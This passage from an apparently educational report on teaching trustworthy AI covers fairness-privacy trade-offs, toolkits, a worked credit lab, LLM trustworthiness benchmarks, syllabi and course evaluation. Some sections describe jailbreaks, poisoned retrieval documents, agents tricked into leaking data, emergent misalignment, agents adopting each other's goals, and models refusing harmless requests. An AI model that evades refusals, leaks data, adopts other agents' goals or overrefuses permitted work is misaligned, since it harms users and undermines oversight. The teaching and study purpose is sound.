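Li and others found in *More RLHF, More Trust?* that training on human preferences with RLHF improves some measures of trustworthiness and worsens others. This is unsurprising, because the RLHF formula has no separate term for privacy or stereotyping. If the people comparing answers don't notice a leaked address, nothing in the training discourages the leak.

Narrower fine-tuning can also interfere with earlier safety training. Cresswell cites work in which aligning a language model on one topic weakened its guardrails and made jailbreaks easier. Fine-tuning to reduce hallucinations can make a model worse at declining questions it cannot answer. A class that trains a small model on preferences should therefore run the same privacy, fairness and refusal tests before and after training.

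### How general the conflicts are

Cresswell makes the widest claim, describing how each property can harm the other in all ten pairs of fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty. For example, fairness training can make a model memorize members of small groups, which exposes them to membership attacks. An attacker can also completely change an explanation without changing the prediction. He concludes that harmful interactions are pervasive and that researchers should stop improving one or two properties in isolation.

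Cresswell's review establishes that for every pair of properties, one can harm the other. It doesn't show how often this happens, because he looked for harms and deliberately left out cases where one property helps another. A student who memorized his list would predict that private training always hurts small groups, and would be wrong on some of the datasets that Demelius and colleagues tested. Cresswell's practical advice is more useful to a teacher, because students can follow it even when they can't predict what they will find. He tells developers to rank the properties before building anything, measure all of them after each change, and settle conflicts by that ranking.

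### Causality as a common language

Binkyte and colleagues propose a way to reduce the conflicts instead of only measuring them. Developers would draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and use it to decide which relationships a model may rely on. In the COMPAS dispute, such a graph might show that heavy policing of black neighbourhoods raises recorded reoffending. Correcting for this could make the predictions both fairer and more accurate. A model that relies on causes should also be robust to changes in the data. The graph could help with privacy too, by showing where noise would hide personal details without destroying useful patterns.

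Causal language suits fairness and robustness well, and students can ask of both what would happen if a particular cause changed. Its link with privacy is much weaker. Binkyte and colleagues say that research on this link is still very limited, and their paper reports no new experiments. They also admit that developers often lack a reliable causal graph, and that some disagreements about fairness are about values.

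The income example raises a harder objection, because the noise error would still be 20 times larger for the group of 50 even if both groups had the same causal structure and spread of incomes. The gap comes from group size, so no graph of the data can remove it.

Causal thinking is more helpful when students apply it to the training process. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov learned most by changing one thing at a time, training with clipping but no noise, then with noise but no clipping. A course that has no week for causal graphs can still teach students to change one thing at a time in every experiment.

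### What the syllabi do

Public schedules are not a reliable way to count sessions on interactions, because a lecture called "Fairness" may cover them. Clear cases are rare among the courses described so far. Duke's 2018 course and the fairness session at UMass Amherst both cover the conflict between fairness and privacy. The UMass instructor, Eugene Bagdasarian, is the first author of the 2019 study (published under the spelling Bagdasaryan), so he is another instructor who teaches what he researches. Alex Gittens's syllabus at RPI lists no session on interactions, though the 20 minutes of discussion after each student seminar could cover them.

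Courses built on one body of mathematics come closer to combining the subjects, but applying the same tool to each property doesn't teach students how the properties affect one another. McMaster's students can apply the data-processing inequality to privacy and to fairness without learning what happens when one model has to satisfy both. Judging by their published plans, most of these courses list the properties and leave students to connect them. That weakens the main argument for a combined course, because students could learn the same things from separate courses with more time for each.

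One 90-minute session, taught after the units on privacy, fairness and robustness, would fix much of this. It needs no new theory, and a plan for it is below.

| Minutes | Activity | What students should be able to say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Predict, in writing, which digit loses most accuracy under private training, then see the 2019 results | Why clipping and noise together did more harm than either alone |
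| 30 | Calculate the income table in pairs and choose a clipping limit for the city | Who gains and who loses from that limit |
| 15 | Find the errors for the two cut-offs on the number line | Why the average hides the harm to the harder class |
| 10 | Turn the four accuracy figures into the attacker's advantage | How a defence against one attack can help another |
| 15 | Read the results for Adult in Demelius and colleagues' study and argue whether private training was unfair there | Which measure the answer depends on |
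| 10 | Pick two properties and design one experiment that could show either a harm or a benefit | What to hold fixed, and what result would prove the prediction wrong |

Students should read Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's short paper after the class, because reading it first would make the opening prediction pointless. A class of medical students could add the guide that Rolli announced, since it covers how the concepts connect and conflict. If the course is behind schedule, a teacher can move the income calculation into the privacy unit, where it takes only half an hour.

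## Setting laboratory work with open-source toolkits

Students can test how the properties affect one another on models they have trained themselves, but they usually need toolkits, which are open-source libraries that measure or enforce a property. UCLA Extension's *Course Syllabus* (2025) requires AIF360 and Fairlearn for fairness, Opacus and PySyft for privacy, and SHAP, LIME and Captum to explain predictions. *51.516 Trustworthy AI*, an elective at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, uses IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Microsoft's Counterfit for attacks.

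A course can also do without toolkits. ETH Zurich names none for its group project, in which students build a system in PyTorch. Building a method teaches students more about how it works, but a combined course rarely has time for them to build a tool for every property.

### What each library does and whether anyone maintains it

Fairlearn computes any measure, such as the false positive rate, separately for each group and reports the gap. It can also correct a model by adjusting the data, the training or the threshold. AIF360, which began at IBM, does much the same and also measures bias in a dataset before training. A class needs only one of them, and Fairlearn is the safer choice because its latest release is more recent. piwheels' *fairlearn* lists version 0.14.0 in June 2026, while the newest release in piwheels' *aif360* is from April 2024. Fairlearn's developers still label it alpha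 software, though, and AIF360 is still being developed. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, which tracks related projects, lists a change to AIF360 in June 2026.

Opacus adds private training to an ordinary PyTorch program. A student passes the model, optimizer and data loader to one function, which returns private versions of all three. Opacus then clips gradients, adds noise and keeps a running total of ε. PyTorch's *Opacus* page offers version 1.6.0, and its latest announced update is a tutorial change from December 2024.

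PySyft lets an analyst run code on data that stay on someone else's server. In a lab, one group can play a hospital that approves requests, and another can play the researchers who send them. The researchers should then try the sickle cell attack from the privacy unit, because two approved exact counts can still expose one patient. Ecosyste.ms' *pysyft* lists a code change in July 2025, which is too old to show that PySyft is still maintained, so a teacher should check before building a lab on it.

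LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (ART) covers four threats: evasion (changing an input to get a wrong output), poisoning the training data, extracting a copy of the model, and inferring facts about the training data. Students can wrap their own classifier in ART, run projected gradient descent, and plot accuracy against the size of the permitted change. Maintenance is slow, and in June 2026 pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed a July 2025 release as the latest. That release also has a security flaw, described in Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, that lets an attacker run code on a machine when one ART component loads a malicious model file. Ordinary labs don't need that component, but the flaw is a good reason to tell students not to load model files from strangers.

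Microsoft's *Counterfit* runs attacks from several other libraries through one set of commands. It supplies practice targets, including a credit-fraud model, and attacks such as HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's outputs. But as of March 2025, the last code change listed on Ecosyste.ms' *Azure/counterfit* page was from October 2023. Counterfit's installation instructions set up Python 3.8, which no longer receives security fixes. A new course should use the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) directly.

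Among the explanation tools, SHAP approximates Shapley values, LIME fits a linear model around one input, and Captum traces a PyTorch network's output back to its inputs or to parts of the network. Version 0.52.0, listed in SHAP's *Release notes* for May 2026, logs a message when SHAP uses only a sample of the background data (the records that define a "typical" value). Students should look for this message because a different sample can give different explanations. piwheels' *lime* shows no release since June 2020, but LIME is simple enough for students to write in an afternoon. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* requires Python 3.10 or later, so Captum can't share an installation with Counterfit, which uses Python 3.8. Teachers should pin the version of every library and test the whole lab on a clean machine the week before.

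### One lab in full

Suppose a bank plans to offer a credit card to everyone whose income a model predicts to be above $50,000. The class uses 10,000 records from ACSIncome, a dataset of US census survey records available through Fairlearn.

1. Before writing any code, students write down which gap matters and what ε they will accept, with reasons. Here they choose the gap in offers to high earners, because a high earner of either sex should have the same chance of a card. They set ε = 2, with δ well below one divided by the number of training records.
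2. They split the records into 6,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing cut-offs and 2,000 for testing. They scale each input by a fixed range, such as age divided by 100. Scaling by an average from the training data would use people's records without counting the privacy loss.
3. They train a logistic regression in PyTorch and use Fairlearn to measure accuracy, both error rates and the share of offers for each sex.
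4. They choose a new cut-off for women that gives high-earning women the same chance of an offer as high-earning men, then measure again on the test records.
5. They retrain the original model with Opacus at ε = 2 and measure again.
6. They choose new cut-offs for the private model, whose scores differ from the first model's, and measure a fourth time.
7. They repeat steps 3 to 6 with five random seeds and report the range, since the noise makes each private model different.

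The table shows one set of invented results. The test records contain 1,000 men, including 500 high earners, and 1,000 women, including 300 high earners.

| Model | Accuracy | High earners offered a card: men, women | Low earners offered a card: men, women | Everyone offered a card: men, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 80%, 60% | 20%, 10% | 50%, 25% |
| Ordinary, new cut-off | 79.3% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 22% | 50%, 39% |
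| Private | 78.0% | 78%, 45% | 22%, 8% | 50%, 19% |
| Private, new cut-off | 75.2% | 78%, 78% | 22%, 30% | 50%, 44% |

Private training widens the gap between high earners from 20 points to 33. The new cut-off closes the gap with or without private training, but it lowers the private model's accuracy more. The cut-off alone lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, and private training alone lowers it by about 2.6. Together they lower it by 5.3, so students who had tested each change separately would have underestimated the combined loss.

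Students should report every column of the table, along with accuracy for each sex, the number of people each percentage is based on, ε, δ, the clipping limit, the noise multiplier and the number of runs. They should also give margins of error. With 500 high-earning men and 300 high-earning women, the first gap of 20 points has a margin of error of about 7 points.

### The usual mistakes

The private model with the new cut-off has the smallest gap in total offers of the four, about 6 points compared with 25 for the ordinary model. But it offers a card to 210 of the 700 low-earning women, three times as many as the ordinary model, and some of them may end up with debts they can't repay. A student who reports only the gap could present this model as the fairest and leave out that risk.

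Students also treat ε as a setting to tune, and may raise it until the accuracy looks acceptable instead of asking how much protection people need. Each setting they try also uses the data again. UMass Amherst has students train with six combinations of clipping limit and noise. If each run had ε = 2, the privacy losses would add up to a limit of 12, so reporting 2 for the best run understates the loss. These repeated runs harm nobody because census records are public, but a company with private records would have to count them.

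The cut-offs also need privacy protection, because the ε from Opacus covers only the 6,000 training records and the new cut-off depends on the incomes of 2,000 other people. One remedy is to count those people by sex, score band and income group, add Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to each count, and choose the cut-offs from the noisy table. Each person appears in one count, so adding or removing a person changes only that count, by one. Because nobody is in both sets, if the table has ε = 1 and the model has ε = 2, each person's privacy loss is at most 2.

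A smaller mistake is to keep using the old data loader. Opacus returns a new one that picks batches at random, as its calculation of ε assumes. A program that uses the old loader can run without an error and report the wrong ε.

Fairlearn's threshold method requires each loan applicant's sex as an input when it makes a decision. A US bank that set separate cut-offs for men and women would probably break credit law, and students should learn this before they recommend the method.

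### What the toolkits leave out

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared six toolkits with what industry practitioners said they needed. The toolkits gave too little guidance on choosing a metric and covered only part of the model-building process. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched practitioners at work. Participants wanted the software to help them learn about fairness and explain results to colleagues who don't write code.

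The danger with explanation tools is trusting them too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used SHAP and a tool for models that people can read directly, observing 11 and surveying 197. The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A lab can test for these problems by asking students to use only the SHAP chart to predict the model's output on a new input.

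The broader criticism is that toolkits reduce a social question to a function call, an example of the formalism trap. In Fairlearn's threshold method, a student chooses a definition of fairness by setting one argument, which defaults to demographic parity whether or not that suits the bank.

The usual dataset, Adult, adds to the problem. It comes from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) points out that this was about the 76th percentile of income overall but the 89th for women. In the dataset, 30 percent of men and 11 percent of women are above it. A model that predicts "no" for everyone is therefore 89 percent accurate for women and 70 percent for men, so a student who compares accuracy alone might conclude that it favours women. Ding and colleagues also found that the effects of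 fairness corrections change with the income threshold. They built ACSIncome and several related datasets as replacements. A class can rerun the lab on ACSIncome with thresholds of $35,000 and $70,000 to see whether its conclusion holds.

Students who start with a ready-made table, even a recent one, may not ask who chose its columns. Fairlearn's guide has a useful exercise on the old Boston Housing dataset, which includes a column calculated from the share of Black residents in each area. The formula for that column contains its creators' assumption about race and house prices. At UMass, each group invents a start-up and creates synthetic data for it, so students have to choose the columns themselves.

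Defenders of toolkits can reply that students discover these limits by using the software. In the bank example, offering cards to high-earning men and women at the same rate means offering them to 394 women. Changing one word to require demographic parity would raise that to 500 if the men's cut-off stayed the same. A student who has to tell the bank which figure to use will learn more than one who only reads that definitions of fairness conflict. This defence holds only if the assignment requires something the software can't produce. SUTD's final project does, because students must propose and defend a complete plan for making one application trustworthy.

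### What plays this part for alignment

No library computes alignment, because there is no agreed formula for it. The nearest equivalent to Fairlearn is Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A test in Inspect has a dataset of prompts, a solver (the steps the model follows to produce an answer) and a scorer that marks the answer. Students can run the same test on several models by changing one setting.

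Students will learn most from the scorer. Suppose a class sends a chatbot 50 requests that it should refuse, and the scorer counts any answer containing "I can't" as a refusal. It counts 45 refusals, or 90 percent. When students read the answers, they find that five of the 45 say "I can't recommend this, but here are the steps", so the real figure is 80 percent. Every Inspect assignment should include a sample of answers that students mark by hand.

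In an interpretability lab, students can use a library such as TransformerLens to record and replace the internal values of a language model like GPT-2. They can run the model on two sentences, copy the values at one layer from the first run into the second, and measure how much the predicted next word changes. This shows where the model uses a piece of information, but not whether the model's aims are good.

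Replicating a published result is most like the credit card lab, because students measure a problem, apply a fix and measure again. UMass's ninth assignment is a good example. Students read *Emergent Misalignment*, which found that training a language model on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tune a model on insecure code for one to three passes through the data and test it. They then repair it by training it on at least 250 examples of good code, on at least 200 preference pairs, or on examples in which the model criticises and rewrites bad code. Finally, they compare the original, damaged and repaired models in a table.

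The assignment asks whether the repair makes the code safer but also makes answers longer or overcautious, the same kind of trade-off as in the bank lab. A teacher should add some questions unrelated to code, since the paper's surprising result came from those. A small model may not reproduce that result, so students should write down beforehand what they would conclude if it doesn't.

### Cost and computing needs

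The table gives rough figures for one group of students, assuming that language model access costs $5 per million tokens and that private training keeps a separate gradient for each of 256 examples in a batch.

| Lab | Equipment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap and new cut-offs | Laptop | None |
| Private logistic regression, 100 inputs | Laptop | About 0.1 MB for the gradients |
| Private network, 10 million weights | Graphics processor | About 10 GB for the gradients |
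| Adversarial training, ten attack steps | Graphics processor | About 11 times the computing of ordinary training |
| Inspect, 200 questions asked ten times | Laptop and paid access | 2 million tokens, or $10 |
| Inspect, 100 agent runs of 500,000 tokens | Isolated machine and paid access | 50 million tokens, or $250 |
| Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights | Graphics processor | 14 GB to hold the weights, or 3.5 GB in compressed form |

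PyTorch's claim that Opacus has little effect on training performance may not hold for students with small machines, because the memory needed to store a separate gradient for each example grows with both the batch size and the model size. In 2024, Opacus added methods that need much less memory. The compressed form in the last row is used in QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, and UMass allows it.

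UCLA Extension asks students for a paid Google Colab account or something similar, but the credit card lab doesn't need one. For ten groups, the Inspect questions would cost about $100 and the agent runs would cost about $2,500. A department with little money should therefore use agents only in a demonstration and have students work with GPT-2, which runs on a laptop.

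## Building a course around trustworthiness surveys of language models

Teachers can plan a whole course on language models around the long trustworthiness surveys and benchmarks that researchers have published since 2023. A benchmark is a set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. These surveys and benchmarks split trustworthiness into dimensions, such as truthfulness, safety and fairness, and each dimension can fill a week or two of a term.

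### Three early maps

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives. Five are toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and machine ethics, which here means recognising that an action is wrong. The other three are robustness to attacks on the wording of an input, to unfamiliar inputs, and to misleading examples in the prompt. The prompt counts in its tables add up to 536,009 per model, of which 60 percent test robustness and 6 percent test fairness.

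The stereotype test combined 16 stereotypes, 24 groups of people and three wordings into 1,152 prompts. The team ran each prompt 25 times under each of three kinds of system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. With ordinary instructions, neither model was strongly biased on most topics. When told to be biased against chosen groups, both agreed with stereotypes, GPT-4 more often. GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was easier to mislead, perhaps because it follows instructions more precisely.

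*Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) treats all these topics as parts of alignment. It divides alignment into seven categories with 29 subcategories, and tests models on eight of the subcategories. More aligned models tended to score better overall, though not equally in every category. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) found in *More RLHF, More Trust?* that preference training does not always improve trustworthiness.

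*TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sets out eight principles: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. It tests 16 models on the first six, using more than 30 datasets. More useful models were generally more trustworthy, and some models refused harmless requests. The paper doesn't test transparency or accountability, probably because you can't examine the company behind a model by prompting the model.

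### What changed by 2026

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes TrustGen, the main successor to TrustLLM. TrustGen covers 19 language models, eight image generators and ten models that take both images and text as input. The biggest change is that it can generate new test cases, so that a model can't score well by memorizing a published test. One module collects material from the web or existing datasets, another turns it into questions with known answers, and a third rewords them. For example, a statement that spitting in public is uncivilized can become a question about whether spitting in public is good behaviour. People then check that the rewording kept the meaning.

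TrustGen also adds a dimension called advanced AI risk, which it tests with two-option scenarios. In one, an engineer can train a traffic model slowly on renewable energy or quickly on fossil fuels, and the benchmark counts renewable energy as correct. The team expects scepticism about this part and calls it a preliminary discussion.

Other successors narrow the subject. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tests five aspects of trustworthiness in models that handle images. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) covers mental health, and its eight dimensions include recognising a crisis and resisting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. No model did well on all eight. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), on education, starts from TrustLLM's list of dimensions but argues that which ones matter depends on where people use the model.

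The newest survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), uses different categories. It separates harmful behaviour from system security and covers interpretability, human control and accountability separately.

The older dimensions have still outlasted any model's scores. In August 2026, *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* used TrustLLM's dimensions to compare small language models, none of which was included in the 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

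### How four courses divide the subject

None of the four courses below takes its weeks directly from a survey.

| Course | What organises the weeks | Fairness | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern, fall 2024 | Attacks, then stages of a system | No class | Part of one class |
| Northeastern, fall 2025 | Attacks, then kinds of system | No class | Two classes |
| UMass Amherst, fall 2025 | Four kinds of risk, with attacks inside each | One class | Two guest lectures |
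| UCLA Extension, fall 2025 | Properties, then language-model safety | One week | No week |

Alina Oprea teaches both Northeastern courses. Northeastern University's *CS 4973 / CS 6983* (2024), "Trustworthy Generative AI", starts with a taxonomy of attacks, then covers poisoned training data, poisoned documents that a chatbot looks up before answering, privacy leaks from fine-tuning, and leaks while the model is in use. One class covers differential privacy and auditing, and another covers unlearning.

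Northeastern University's *CY 4100* (2025) has no class on either. It has separate classes on the security of agents, the privacy of agents, and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The later course has a different title and also covers older kinds of model, so it is not simply a revision of the earlier one. Still, a course organized around attacks can easily add new technology, because the teacher only has to ask how someone would attack it.

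UMass Amherst labels its classes "Privacy", "Security", "Societal" and "Environmental", which look like a survey's dimensions, but most of the material concerns attacks. Even the environmental class uses a paper on attacks that make a reasoning model waste computing power. The labels still leave room for questions that a security course might skip. In one assignment, students write five scenarios for an AI agent that holds users' data, try to trick it into sharing data that is inappropriate for the context, then add a defence and measure the attacks again.

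The UCLA Extension course comes closest to being organized as a list of properties, though it spends four of its eleven weeks on security, safety, alignment and testing of generative models, and another on regulation.

### What a survey gives a teacher

Basing a course on a survey helps keep subjects that instructors tend to drop. Fairness has four of the 29 subcategories in *Trustworthy LLMs*, or 14 percent, compared with 8 percent of the sessions in the technical courses counted earlier. A teacher who follows the list would have to remove fairness deliberately rather than forget it. Surveys do less to ensure that each subject is covered in depth. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the safety chapter runs for eight pages, while the fairness and privacy chapters begin on the same page.

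The survey also supplies papers for each week, but a teacher will need to add recent ones. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of the TrustNLP workshop, describes the benchmarks as snapshots of a single moment and the workshop's papers as a record of how the problems changed. Students would see that change by reading one paper from each period.

A benchmark can be cheap to use in class if students run only a small part of it. At 2023 prices, running all of DecodingTrust cost about $9,000 on GPT-4 and about $517 on GPT-3.5, but a single run of its simplest fairness test, with 1,200 prompts, cost $1.13 on GPT-4. Students could run that test with two wordings of the instructions. If changing the wording moves a model's score by six points and two models differ by three, they shouldn't rank the models. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) argues more generally that a score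 describes a model together with a test procedure, including details such as the order of the options.

### Where the dimensions and scores mislead

The dimensions of trustworthiness overlap, and surveys classify topics differently. Privacy is its own dimension in TrustLLM but a subcategory of safety for Liu and colleagues. Awareness of emotions falls under machine ethics in TrustLLM, according to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), and under social norms for Liu and colleagues. DecodingTrust uses jailbreaking prompts to test toxicity, stereotypes and ethics, so low scores in all three could come from one weakness.

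*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains how to check whether dimensions are separate. Tests of the same dimension should agree with each other and agree less with tests of other dimensions. If two toxicity tests correlate at 0.5 across a group of models, but one of them correlates at 0.8 with a stereotype test, the results give little reason to treat toxicity as a separate dimension.

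Scores also bunch together near the top, which researchers call saturation. On MoralChoice, one of the ethics datasets in TrustGen, 16 of the 19 language models scored about 97 percent or more. The scores are consistent with a set of 197 questions, so the difference between 98.98 and 99.49 percent would be one answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that such gaps may be no larger than the effects of chance, prompt wording or leaked test questions. New test questions solve the leak problem, but scores will still bunch together if the new questions are just as easy.

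Other tests stop measuring what they were built to measure. DecodingTrust asked about events that happened after the models' training data ended, and scored the answers with

reliability = RR + (1 − RR) × accuracy

where RR is the share of questions the model refuses and accuracy covers the ones it answers. Refusing was sensible for GPT-4, which could not know the answers. A newer model may have read about those events in training, so the same questions partly test its memory. If it answers everything and gets 80 percent right, it scores 0.8, while a model that refuses everything scores 1.

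Overall averages are also a problem because one column can account for almost all of the difference between two models. TrustGen gives GPT-4o an average of 82.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78.56, but without the column for advanced AI risk, the averages are 82.62 and 82.37. That column, which consists of two-option scenarios, counts as much as all the safety tests together.

The same table appears to contain a copying error. For 16 of the 19 language models, the fairness and privacy scores are identical to two decimal places. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B a privacy score of 79.44, but Huang and colleagues report a privacy rate of 57.78 percent in their text. Using that figure would lower the model's average from 82.41 to 79.31, a large drop given that only 0.34 points separate the top four models. A teacher can hand out the table without mentioning the error and ask students whether they would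 use it to choose a model.

Better statistics would catch some of these problems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that definitions were often missing or contested and that researchers rarely ran statistical tests.

Prompts have limits that better statistics would not remove. Like a privacy audit, a prompt can expose a leak, such as the Enron email addresses that DecodingTrust extracted, but it can't prove a privacy guarantee. Behaviour over long periods is also hard to test with prompts. For example, a question about which data centre to choose would not have revealed that the agents behind the attack on Hugging Face would adopt each other's goals.

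### Twelve weeks from one survey

The list in *Trustworthy LLMs* is the most detailed, so it is a good one to try as a syllabus. The table takes the list's 29 subcategories from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026). The middle column spreads them over twelve weeks in the survey's order. The last column merges repeated subcategories and uses the time saved for subjects missing from the list.

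| Week | Following the survey | After merging the repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, hallucination, inconsistency | The same, with propaganda |
| 2 | Miscalibration, sycophancy | The same, with mental health and awareness of emotions |
| 3 | Violence, unlawful conduct, harms to minors, adult content | Added: preference training and over-optimization |
| 4 | Mental health, privacy violation | Refusals and jailbreaks: week 3's old topics, cyberattacks, social engineering, toxicity, prompt attacks |
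| 5 | Injustice, stereotype bias | Privacy violation, leaked copyrighted text |
| 6 | Preference bias, disparate performance | Added: differential privacy |
| 7 | Propaganda, cyberattacks | Injustice, disparate performance |
| 8 | Social engineering, leaked copyrighted text | Stereotype bias, preference bias, cultural insensitivity |
| 9 | Interpretability, logical reasoning, causal reasoning | The same |
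| 10 | Toxicity, awareness of emotions, cultural insensitivity | Distribution shift, interventional effects, poisoning |
| 11 | Prompt attacks, distribution shift | Added: certification |
| 12 | Interventional effects, poisoning | Added: agents on long tasks |

Interventional effects are changes that a model causes in the data it later meets, as when people alter their behaviour because of its decisions.

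Students following the middle column would meet jailbreaks in weeks 3, 7, 8 and 11, because each of those weeks involves whether a model refuses a request and how users get around the refusal. They would also study memorized training text twice, as a privacy problem in week 4 and a copyright problem in week 8. The propaganda material in week 7 repeats much of the material on misinformation, except that a person is spreading the misinformation deliberately.

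The largest gap, surprisingly for a survey about alignment, is that no subcategory covers how developers align a model. Students would therefore spend twelve weeks on the results of preference training without learning the method. The list also omits differential privacy, certification and agents, and its closest topic to the conflict between fairness definitions is disparate performance.

Merging the repeats reduces the survey's material to eight weeks and frees four. Preference training now comes before refusals, so that students know why a model refuses, and differential privacy comes right after the leaks it limits. The income calculation, which shows that privacy noise hurts small groups more, can then lead from week 6 into the fairness weeks.

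The plan leaves no time for project presentations. A teacher who needs a week for them should combine weeks 1 and 2, since students can explore false answers, overconfidence and flattery by prompting a model in a single assignment. The four added weeks are harder to shorten because students can't learn those subjects by questioning a chatbot. In the last week, a class that can't afford to run agents can read transcripts of agents that others have run.

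## Checking whether students learn from a combined course

Most of the published evidence on these courses consists of students' own reports of what they learned. A short search found no controlled comparison of a combined course with separate courses on the same subjects. The studies are small, and most have no control group.

### What students say they learned

The study closest to a test of a combined course is in a doctoral dissertation from North Carolina State University, *Safety, AI Ethics, and Education* (Alvarez, 2025). Alvarez taught a 15-week elective to 29 students, with learning objectives covering fairness, privacy, adversarial attacks and explanation. Students rated their confidence on 22 objectives, such as choosing a fairness metric for a given context, at the start and end of the term. Average confidence rose on all 22 (p < 0.0005 for each).

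Alvarez treats this as strong evidence that the course caused the rise, but the p-values show only that chance is an unlikely explanation. Students may have gained confidence from other classes, or have given generous ratings to a researcher who was also their teacher. A knowledge test would have been better evidence, but the two versions of Alvarez's test aren't comparable. The first had nine multiple-choice questions followed by longer ones that most students left blank. The second had 50 multiple-choice questions, and Alvarez had revised it to match what she taught.

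At Shibaura Institute of Technology, 19 of the 35 students answered a questionnaire after the seven-week course. Tan and colleagues report that 84 percent of them, or 16 students, thought they had at least "somewhat achieved" the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety. The share of the whole class would be 46 percent if all the students who didn't answer disagreed, and 91 percent if they all agreed. The figures for machine-learning basics and knowledge of applications were also 84 percent, with 11 percent choosing the lowest rating each time, so students may have been rating the course as a whole rather than three separate kinds of learning. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't quiz students before and after the course or have the reports marked blind.

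Of the 65 students in Harvard's AI safety course, 44 responded to the official evaluation. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. The teaching staff's questionnaire got 21 answers. Students asked for more technical lectures, more on interpretability, optional problem sets, and more time to challenge guest speakers.

Some Shibaura students also wanted coding or short demonstrations. In North Carolina, some wanted less coding, while others wanted Python as a prerequisite. These requests probably depend on who enrolled. Harvard's students had replicated a research result to apply, so their wish for harder material isn't surprising.

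The evidence that students learn is no better for courses that teach these topics separately. *Explainability in Machine Learning*, a study of a course on explanation alone, relies on ratings from 16 master's students.

### Whether one subject helps with another

*Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (Yacoby, 2026) describes an undergraduate course at Wellesley College that pairs each piece of mathematics with an ethical problem. For example, students learn that the standard way to fit a regression minimises average error, which favours the majority group. They then add a hidden variable to the model and work out whether this helps the minority group.

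Of the 16 students, 12 answered the questionnaire. All 12 agreed that the mathematics improved their understanding of the ethics, and nine agreed that the ethics improved their understanding of the mathematics. These answers support teaching the two together, but they are only the students' opinions, and Yacoby notes that the study had no control group.

*Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) reports a study at the University of Colorado Boulder that added explanation, fairness and privacy to a graduate machine-learning course. In the final project, teams detected depression from recorded speech, checked whether the data leaked personal information, and tried to reduce bias. The study measured students' opinions by having them rate 28 statements about AI ethics before and after the course, and their reasoning through short essays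 about three systems, including one that ranked job applicants.

The ratings didn't change significantly. Students already agreed strongly at the start that designers should consider ethics, scoring 2.5 on a scale with a maximum of 3. In the introductory course described in *Computational Thinking with Computer Vision* (2025), awareness of ethics also began high and didn't rise significantly. In Colorado, the essays did improve, from an average depth of 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 3. The ratings barely correlated with the depth of the essays, so a student who agrees that fairness matters may still reason poorly about a particular system.

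The Colorado study had no control group, only 33 students completed both surveys, and the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had used AI to write the essays. They also had to leave fairness out of the analysis because, when two other markers rechecked a sample, each agreed with the first marker about the depth of the fairness discussion only about half the time.

### A comparison an instructor could run

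The easiest method is to compare this year's students with earlier ones. *Learning by Teaching* (2025) did this for a computer science course in which students taught the material to a language model, comparing scores only on coursework that had stayed the same. Assignment and project scores rose significantly, but exam scores did not. A teacher who adds a session on how the properties interact could reuse last year's exam questions. Comparing homework scores between years is less reliable because the AI tools students use will have improved.

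Random assignment would be more convincing:

1. Recruit students who know basic machine learning, and use a lottery to put them in two groups.
2. Give both groups the same teachers and the same 36 hours on privacy, fairness and robustness. The combined group has joint labs and a session on interactions. The other group takes three separate four-week modules, with extra practice in place of the joint work.
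3. Test everyone before and after. Half of the questions concern one property, and half describe a new case in which two properties interact.
4. Have two people mark the answers without knowing which group each student was in.

Keeping the hours equal matters because students who took three full courses would learn more just by studying for longer. The combined course succeeds if its students do better on the interaction questions and about as well on the others. If they do better on the interaction questions but worse on the others, the department has to decide how much depth to give up.

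For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 16(1 − r²)/d²

students. Here d is the difference between the groups, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and r is the correlation between the first test and the last. If marks have a standard deviation of 15, a difference of 7.5 marks gives d = 0.5. Without a first test, each group needs 64 students. With a first test and r = 0.7, each needs about 33. Detecting a difference of 4.5 marks would take about 91 in each group. These numbers are a little optimistic because one unusually good or bad class affects a whole group at once.

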